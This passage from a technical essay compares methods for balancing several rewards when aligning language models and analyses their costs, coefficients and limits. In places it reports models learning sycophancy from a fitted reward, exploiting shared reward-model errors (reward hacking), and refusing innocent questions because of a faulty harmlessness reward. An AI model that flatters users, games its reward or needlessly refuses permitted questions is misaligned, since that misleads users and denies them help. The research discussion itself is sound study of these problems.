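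The payments weaken a reward's effect even when there is only one player, and so no conflict between rewards to resolve. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, their scores are 1 and 0, and τ = 0.1. Applying the full score would raise the first token's probability to 99.995%. In the game, the player's best offer is about 0.195, because a higher payment would cost the player more than it gained. This offer raises the first token's probability to only 87.5%.

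Chen and colleagues prove that the result of the game maximises the user's weighted sum of rewards minus two penalties. One is the KL penalty multiplied by the number of rewards, and the other grows when any token becomes much less likely than before. CAGE therefore still optimises a weighted sum, but with stronger protection against large changes. Comparing it with GenARM at several penalty strengths would show how much the game contributes.

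The reported gains are large. In this table, a 7-billion-parameter and a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

| Method | Hypervolume (7B) | Mean inner product (7B) | Hypervolume (65B) | Mean inner product (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.1 | 0.513 | – | – |
| GenARM | 110.7 | 0.506 | 262.2 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.6 | 0.502 | 222.0 | 0.657 |
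| CAGE | 261.3 | 0.795 | 356.3 | 0.828 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hypervolume gain on the smaller model as more than 200%, but the figures give a gain of 129% over MOD. They also describe MOD as combining models "in parameter space", which is a different method, so the MOD row may not be a fair test of MOD. The same reward models supplied the initial rewards and graded the final answers, so the scores can't be used to tell whether CAGE exploits errors in those models.

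With three rewards and a LLaMA-2 chat model, CAGE's advantage over GenARM nearly disappeared. CAGE had a hypervolume of 7.26 and GenARM had 7.17. CAGE did better on trade-offs that involved helpfulness and worse on some others.

### Choosing coefficients for the worst case

A user may have no coefficients in mind and simply want no quality to be bad. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, handle this case with a method called RMOD. It solves

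$$\max_\pi \min_\mu\; \sum_i \mu_i V_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $V_i$ is a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. The inner minimum finds the coefficients under which the model looks worst, and the outer maximum improves the model under those coefficients.

RMOD does this for blocks of text instead of single tokens. The base model writes 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each, and the value functions score them on every reward. A short calculation finds the worst-case coefficients, and RMOD keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum. Suppose three candidates have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (5, 3). With equal coefficients, the first would have the highest weighted sum, 5.5. But harmlessness is the lower score for all three, so the worst-case coefficients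 put all the weight on harmlessness, and RMOD selects the second.

A weakness of RMOD is that the scale a developer picks for each reward largely determines which one it protects. In the example, adding 10 to every harmlessness score would make helpfulness the worst reward and reverse the choice.

GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the base model, Gemma 2 2B, on the worse of helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for the same procedure with equal coefficients and 54.6% for GRPO training on an equally weighted sum of the rewards. With about 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so the benefit of worst-case coefficients over equal ones is uncertain. Son and colleagues report larger differences when reward models did the scoring. They also tested up to 10 values at once, such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD stayed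 ahead of equal coefficients, though both did worse as the number of values grew.

### Doing without reward models

All these methods need a trained model for each new preference, or at least new training. MATO, from Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, gets its rewards by prompting the language model itself. If $c_k$ is an instruction such as "use concise language", the reward for a token is

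$$\hat R_k(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This is the formula that recovers a reward from an expert, with the instructed model used in place of the expert. The result can only be as good as the model's ability to follow the instruction.

MATO also changes the coefficients as the answer grows. It adds up each preference's rewards so far, $\hat R_k$, and sets

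$$\lambda_k \;\propto\; \lambda_k^{\text{initial}}\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau},$$

so a preference that the answer has neglected gains influence. It then multiplies the instructed models' probabilities, includes one more copy of the model that has all the instructions at once, and amplifies the result over 80 small calculations per token.

The adjustment can override the user's choice of coefficients. If the user sets them to 0.9 and 0.1, the accumulated rewards are 5 and 1, and τ = 1 (the value used in the experiments), the new coefficients are 0.14 and 0.86. The accumulated rewards are sums over tokens, so gaps this large between them are more likely in long answers. Raising τ keeps the coefficients closer to the user's choice.

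In the main test, each of 945 questions came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each one.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: average score | Lowest of the four | Llama-3.1-8B: average score | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 | 3.36 | 2.04 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.97 | 2.96 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 4.03 | 3.10 |
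| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 4.08 | 3.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from stating the preferences in the prompt. OPAD, an earlier method that also derives its reward from a prompt but treats all the preferences as one, accounts for most of the rest. The evidence for MATO is stronger when the user wants to vary the balance between preferences. As the coefficients on helpfulness and humour varied from 0 to 1, MATO's Pareto front was much better than those of the other training-free methods. Luo and colleagues found that MOD and two other trained methods responded more smoothly to the coefficients but had lower rewards overall.

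### What each method costs to run

For $k$ rewards, the methods need the following models and computation.

| Method | Trained beforehand | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter interpolation | $k$ experts | 1 |
| MOD | $k$ experts | $k$ |
| DeRa | 1 expert | 2 |
| GenARM | $k$ small reward models | 1 large, $k$ small |
| PARM, UniARM | 1 small reward model | 1 large, 1 small |
| CAGE | $k$ small reward models | 1 large, $k$ small, plus the solver |
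| RMOD | $k$ value functions | 16 for each token it keeps, plus scoring each block |
| MATO | Nothing | $k + 2$ |

MOD can save memory by storing the experts as adapters on one frozen model, but it must still run the model once per expert. All methods that multiply probabilities from different networks need the networks to share a vocabulary, so that each token represents the same piece of text in all of them. They also need the full list of next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold.

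RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the base model's 0.32. Generating and scoring 16 candidates accounts for nearly all of this time, since the same procedure with fixed coefficients took 3.14 seconds. Son and colleagues removed the delay by training a model to imitate RMOD's answers. This model ran at the base model's speed and won 57.9% of comparisons, 1.2 points below RMOD, but its balance between rewards is fixed again.

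Avoiding training saves less time than it appears to. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, MATO took 0.16 seconds per token and no training, while the conditioned model RiC took 0.05 seconds per token after 3.4 hours of training. If both figures refer to the same hardware, MATO's slower generation cancels out the time saved on training after about 111,000 tokens, or about 220 answers of 500 tokens. Running the instructed copies in parallel reduced MATO's time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token, which delays that point only a little. MATO therefore makes most sense for preferences that few people request, because training a model soon saves time overall for popular ones.

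## Choosing the coefficients, and the errors they cannot correct

Every method that sets the balance between rewards at the time of use needs a way to choose the coefficients. Putting 0.5 on each of two rewards does not necessarily give them equal influence, because the effect depends on the units of the rewards and on how the experts were trained, neither of which users can see.

### A coefficient is not a preference

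The best λ for interpolation can differ from the user's own coefficients, and a model with a single parameter θ shows what it costs to ignore this. Let the two rewards be

$$R_1 = -\theta^2, \qquad R_2 = -4(\theta - 1)^2.$$

The expert for the first reward is at θ = 0 and the expert for the second is at θ = 1. Interpolating with a coefficient of λ on the second expert therefore gives θ = λ. A user who puts a coefficient of μ on the second reward loses

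$$(1-\mu)\,\lambda^2 + 4\mu\,(1-\lambda)^2,$$

which is smallest at λ = 4μ/(1 + 3μ).

| User's coefficient on $R_2$ | Best λ | Loss at best λ | Loss if λ = μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.256 |

The best coefficient for a user who values the two rewards equally is λ = 0.8. An even mixture, λ = 0.5, suits a user who values the first reward four times as much as the second.

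Changing the units of a reward has the same effect. If a developer divides $R_2$ by 4, neither expert changes, but the best λ for equal coefficients moves from 0.8 to 0.5. Equal coefficients now represent a different user's preferences, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either version of "equal". A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so this problem affects any coefficient that multiplies them.

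Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward by the spread of its scores among the sampled responses, which gives the coefficients a common unit. But when all the responses are harmless, as for a recipe request, tiny differences in harmlessness count as much as large differences do for a dangerous request.

Engineers had trouble choosing these coefficients before users did. A common reward for teaching a simulated humanoid to walk is its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, and Rame and colleagues note that α is hard to set. They trained one expert with α = 0 and another with α = 1, then interpolated between them. Someone can then watch the resulting gaits and pick one, which is much easier than guessing how the humanoid will walk if α = 0.3.

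The same approach works for text. Setting λ = μ is reasonable if the model was trained with the two equal, as conditioned models are, or if the developer combines the probabilities of well-trained experts that share a KL penalty. Otherwise, choosing λ on validation data is safer, especially if the rewards have different scales or the user's reward isn't a weighted sum. This requires a way to score outputs by what the user wants.

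If the only available score is the user's own judgement, a direct search takes more comparisons than a user is likely to make. Testing eleven values of λ with 200 comparisons each takes 2,200 in total, and each measured win rate still has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even if all eleven models were equally good, the apparent winner would look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each comparison.

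### Asking the user

The simplest way to set the coefficients is to state them directly, as with the percentages that Lee and colleagues put in the prompt. But few people know whether they want 80% harmlessness or 70%, and describing their preferences in words may not be much easier. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, argue that writing out complex tastes is mentally demanding and gives imprecise results.

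Written instructions are nevertheless widely used to personalise language models, and they don't require mixing rewards. A setting for tone or length in a commercial assistant could just add a sentence to the prompt, so it is no evidence that the company trained the model on several rewards.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, compared written instructions with preferences inferred from choices. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated model responses and wrote their own instructions for a model. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Their method, PReF, reached 76.7% after five choices per user and 80.2% after ten. However, the comparison probably favours PReF, because a language model judged the responses and PReF had learned from choices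 that language models made on behalf of PRISM participants.

### Inferring preferences from a few comparisons

PReF treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that all users share, and learns both the coefficients and the base rewards from data. The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry is the response that person preferred. The method splits this table into coefficients for each person and base rewards for each response. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and fits the coefficients by logistic regression with a penalty on large values.

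PReF also chooses which pair of responses to ask about next by estimating which would be most informative given the answers so far. Fifteen pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

These coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so their overall size matters too. Coefficients of (2, 1) and (4, 2) rank all responses in the same order, but the second set describes a person who chooses more consistently. If the first set predicts a choice with 73% probability, the second predicts it with 88%. Many different sets of base rewards also fit the same data, so a coefficient can only be interpreted together with the base reward it multiplies. To find out what their base rewards measured, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label them from high- and low-scoring responses, with names such as "Informal vs. Formal".

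The first test of PReF used 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a taste for brevity. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a user, PReF's responses beat those of the initial model 77%, 83% and 85% of the time. VPL, an earlier method that summarises a user's answers with a neural network, reached 78%, 80% and 80%. PReF's advantage over a single reward model for everyone was more than 25% on these users but only about 10% on PRISM. The drop is unsurprising, since the simulated users were built to disagree in a few clear ways.

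The most useful test involved 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses for 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices. On the remaining 15 prompts, volunteers preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). No volunteer saw responses personalised for somebody else, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

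The main obstacle to wider use of PReF is that its training data must include many people's judgements of the same pairs of responses. Few datasets have this overlap, and PRISM was collected in a way that prevents it. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used synthetic judgements, about 50 per prompt.

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, train a network to turn a user's comparisons into a list of numbers, which a reward model takes as an extra input. The network encodes each comparison separately and averages the results, so it accepts any number of comparisons in any order. The method doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum, and the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand which qualities people disagree about.

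In the synthetic test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1, and two equally common kinds of user agreed about low options but had opposite preferences among high ones. They disagreed on half of all pairs, so a model that knows nothing about the user can be right at most 75% of the time.

| Comparisons from the user | Measured accuracy (%) | Best possible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
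| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 99.98 |

The last column follows from the set-up. These simulated users never make mistakes, so one comparison on which the two kinds of user disagree is enough to identify which kind a user is. The network does well after ten comparisons but makes poor use of the first few.

In a harder test with real model responses, Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated users who each cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, and kept only the pairs of responses on which these users would disagree. Real people don't fall into two such types, and most pairs reveal little about a person's preferences. A deployed system would have to find the informative pairs itself, as PReF is designed to do.

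A small number of comparisons also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If someone picks the shorter answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for how often they prefer shorter answers runs from 35% to 93%, so they may not prefer them at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for giving each user a single set of coefficients with no measure of uncertainty, and for estimating each user separately, without using patterns that many users share. A system that tracked the uncertainty could keep a user's coefficients close to the average user's until it had enough evidence to change them.

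### Choosing a response instead of a coefficient

If the user needs only one good answer, a system can search for it directly without choosing coefficients. UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, generates a pool of varied responses to a question and shows the user two at a time. One is the best response according to the current estimate of the user's taste. The other is the response that could beat it by the largest margin under any taste that still fits the user's choices. The search ends when no response could beat the current best by more than a set margin.

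UserAlign finishes quickly by assuming that the user never makes a mistake, so each choice rules out every taste that contradicts it. A careless click can therefore rule out the user's real taste. The researchers defend the assumption for short sessions on a single task, where people usually know what they want.

UserAlign was tested with 960 paid participants, some playing a character described to them and others following their own preferences. The table shows how often participants following their own preferences preferred the selected response to the generative model's default.

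| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions (pool of 20) | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food suggestions (pool of 20) | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images (pool of 40) | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images (pool of 40) | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

"Random pairs" fits the same kind of preference model to choices between randomly selected responses. The figures for random pairs and UserAlign each have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the advantage of picking the pairs carefully is uncertain here, especially for images. The advantage was larger when participants played a character. Asking people for comparisons clearly helped in every case, though participants had probably already chosen the winning response at least once.

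UserAlign takes ten comparisons to choose among 20 responses, roughly half the 19 that a simple knockout would take. That is still a lot of work for one dinner suggestion, and the user has to start again with the next question. Coefficients take a similar number of comparisons to estimate, but they can then be used for every later prompt.

### Reading the preference from the prompt

Some methods don't require users to specify their preferences. Karouzos and Aletras mention self-guided alignment, a 2026 method that infers preferences from the prompt. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) adds a small module that predicts suitable coefficients for each prompt and passes them to an existing multi-reward method. The paper includes a proof that coefficients adapted to the prompt outperform fixed ones. In one sense this has to be true, because a rule that can vary the coefficients by prompt can also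 keep them fixed. The proof doesn't show whether a module trained on limited data will find good coefficients.

Prompts contain some clues about which trade-off a user wants. For example, someone who asks for a one-line definition probably doesn't want thoroughness. But a doctor and a worried patient can type the same question about a drug and need different answers, and a system that sees only the prompt can't tell which of them is asking. Automatic coefficients are also harder to contest, since the user may not know that the system has chosen any.

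### When adjustment reduces misspecification

Rame and colleagues present choosing λ as a way to reduce reward misspecification. Their Lemma 1 supports this when the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies and the interpolated models cover the Pareto front.

The same proof also applies to any user whose reward is a function of the average proxy scores that increases with each score, such as the product of completeness and accuracy when both are positive. No other model can dominate the best model for this user, so that model lies on the front and some λ reaches its scores. The user can't express this preference as coefficients, but can still find a suitable λ on validation data.

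The argument fails for people who want something that none of the proxies measure, or who want less of a quality beyond a certain point. It also fails for someone who judges each response by its weakest quality, because average scores don't show how the qualities combine within a single response.

Rame and colleagues also simulated users whose preferences aren't weighted sums of the training rewards. They interpolated between two image-captioning experts, one trained on BLEU-1 and the other on ROUGE, and scored the captions on metrics that neither expert had been trained on. On these metrics, the mixtures scored above the straight line between the two experts' scores. The best interpolation coefficient λ depended on the metric. For BLEU-2, which is closely related to BLEU-1, it was near the BLEU-1 expert.

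This is evidence that interpolation can help with a reward that no model was trained on, but it covers only mild misspecification. BLEU-2 compares captions with the same human references as the two training rewards. If those references leave out what a blind user needs to know about an image, none of the three metrics will measure it. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that the starting model got 1 and the worst model 0, which shows the shape of the curves but hides how small the differences are.

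### Errors that every proxy shares

Suppose two reward models both overrate padding.

| Response | Helpfulness proxy | Accuracy proxy | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Padded answer | 9 | 8 | 4 |

With a coefficient of $\mu_1$ on helpfulness, the direct answer scores $6 + \mu_1$ and the padded one scores $8 + \mu_1$, so the padded answer wins by 2 points whatever the coefficients are. In general, if one response beats another on every proxy, it also wins on every weighted sum with non-negative coefficients.

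It helps to split each proxy into three parts: the quality it should measure, $U_i$, an error that all the proxies share, $B$, and an error of its own, $e_i$. Since the coefficients sum to 1,

$$\sum_i \mu_i R_i = \sum_i \mu_i U_i + B + \sum_i \mu_i e_i.$$

The shared error has the same size whatever the coefficients are. The separate errors partly cancel if they are independent. With two proxies and equal coefficients, the standard deviation of the combined separate errors is 71% of a single proxy's. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 91%. A user with strong priorities therefore gets less protection from averaging than a user who wants an even balance.

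Sometimes only one proxy is faulty, like the harmlessness reward that led Lee and colleagues' models to refuse innocent questions. A user can lower the coefficient on that reward to reduce needless refusals, but this also reduces protection from harmful answers, because the coefficient scales both the quality the reward is meant to measure and its error. Lowering the coefficient during training may also only delay the damage, as Li and colleagues found.

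Combining reward models has the same limitation. A reward-model ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, while WARM, a method from 2024, averages their parameters to produce a single model. Both aim to make one proxy more reliable rather than to balance different qualities. In their summary of this work, Li and colleagues say that the combined models share systematic errors, so both methods reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

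Adding more models to the ensemble soon stops helping much. If the shared and separate errors each have a standard deviation of 1, one model's total error has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging the scores of ten models reduces it to 1.05, and no number of models can bring it below 1. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a large part of their error, since they all learn from the same labellers' mistakes. Using the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average doesn't help with a flaw that every model has. In the table, the padded answer would still rank higher, because its lower score is 8 and the direct answer's is 6.

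Correcting a shared error requires new information about it, such as comparisons in which people reject padding or a separate measure of padding that training can penalise.

### Editing the reward itself

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) build a reward out of many separate measures, so that a developer can find and change an unwanted incentive. They started from Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave and, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, turned it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback.

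Their experiments used 89 of these criteria with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate responses on the criteria and used the document to rank them. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings, then changed selected coefficients by hand. For each prompt, they took the candidate with the highest reward under the new coefficients and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. A developer has to train the model again after every change to the coefficients, unlike a user who adjusts λ.

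The method exposed a problem with sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion. The grader measured it by comparing a response with new responses to the same request with the user's opinion removed. Gemma's fitted reward had a positive coefficient on sycophancy, although the document discourages it. Qwen's coefficient was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.

The researchers then penalised sycophancy and asked the models to rate texts that users said they liked or disliked. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training, but some of it remained, partly because of grading errors. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same rankings could have contained the same incentive for sycophancy, and the developer would have had no coefficient to change.

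Gaebler and colleagues also checked for side effects. They raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount, in steps based on the spread of the original reward. This moved all three models' answers towards conservative positions, even on political topics absent from training, and had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the reward for helpfulness made answers both more helpful and more harmful. It also made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when it had been pushed strongly towards conservative positions. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models did worse than the originals.

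The coefficients gave largely separate control over two things the researchers measured. The researchers changed only a few of the criteria, so the result may not hold for the rest.

Leaving information out of a reward can also be useful. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion measures whether a response treats people differently because of their demographic group, but not which group benefits, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

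The developer has no control over behaviour that the criteria omit, and the model may learn to exploit the omission. These experiments would rarely reveal such exploitation, because they only involved selecting from a fixed pool of responses, whereas reinforcement learning would optimise the reward far more strongly.

### Who should set the limits

Someone has to choose the balance between rewards, even if it is fixed before training. Rame and colleagues argue that fixed coefficients leave this choice to engineers, who have to guess what people will want and often don't document their reasons. They cite Kirk and colleagues, who warn of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a small and mostly American group of paid labellers shapes a model for everyone. Adjustable coefficients make the choice explicit and let people change it as their needs change. They could also serve groups whose preferences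 are lost when preferences are averaged.

The most obvious risk of adjustability is that a user sets the coefficient on harmlessness to zero. Rame and colleagues also take a less obvious risk from Kirk's team, that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. Rame and colleagues add that this could make public debate more polarised, though they don't measure any of these effects.

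Inferring preferences from comparisons makes the second risk harder to avoid. Someone who usually picks the answer that agrees with them will get coefficients that favour agreement, without having asked for flattery. The comparisons alone don't show whether this is a preference to respect or a bias to correct. Users who state their preferences at least have a chance to notice what they are asking for.

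Rame and colleagues support Kirk's proposal of "personalization within bounds" and suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could provide the bounds. Users could then choose any mixture of these experts. But if one expert is trained only for helpfulness, a user could still choose that expert alone.

The developer could also require a minimum coefficient on harmlessness, but this would not directly limit how harmful a response can be. In the earlier example of a risky question, the full answer scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and the refusal scores 1 and 9. With a minimum of 0.3 on harmlessness, a user who wants as much help as possible still gets the full answer, by a weighted score of 6.2 to 3.4. The refusal wins only when the coefficient is above 0.5, and that threshold varies from question to question. A minimum harmlessness score for each response, or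 a gate that rewards helpfulness only when the response is safe enough, would limit harm more directly. Both still depend on an accurate harmlessness reward.

Organisations that run a service might also want to change the balance. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a tutoring service that puts learning ahead of doing what the student asks. They also suggest that a model for trusted biologists in a controlled setting could give information that a general assistant should withhold. In both cases, the organisation has a better claim than the user to set the limit, because it knows the setting and can check who has access.

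The political experiment is a reason to watch developers as well. By changing two coefficients, the researchers moved a model's answers across roughly the range that existing models cover, and the shift carried over to topics that were not in the training data. A company could make the same change without telling anyone. Publishing the coefficients would let outsiders see this bias in the reward, if the criteria measure what their names suggest.

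It makes sense to give users the most freedom over style and length, where a bad choice mainly affects the person who made it and is easy to reverse. The case for firm limits is strongest when an answer could help someone hurt other people. It is harder to decide how much control users should have over political slant and flattery, because they may be content with the answers and the damage may only become visible across many conversations.
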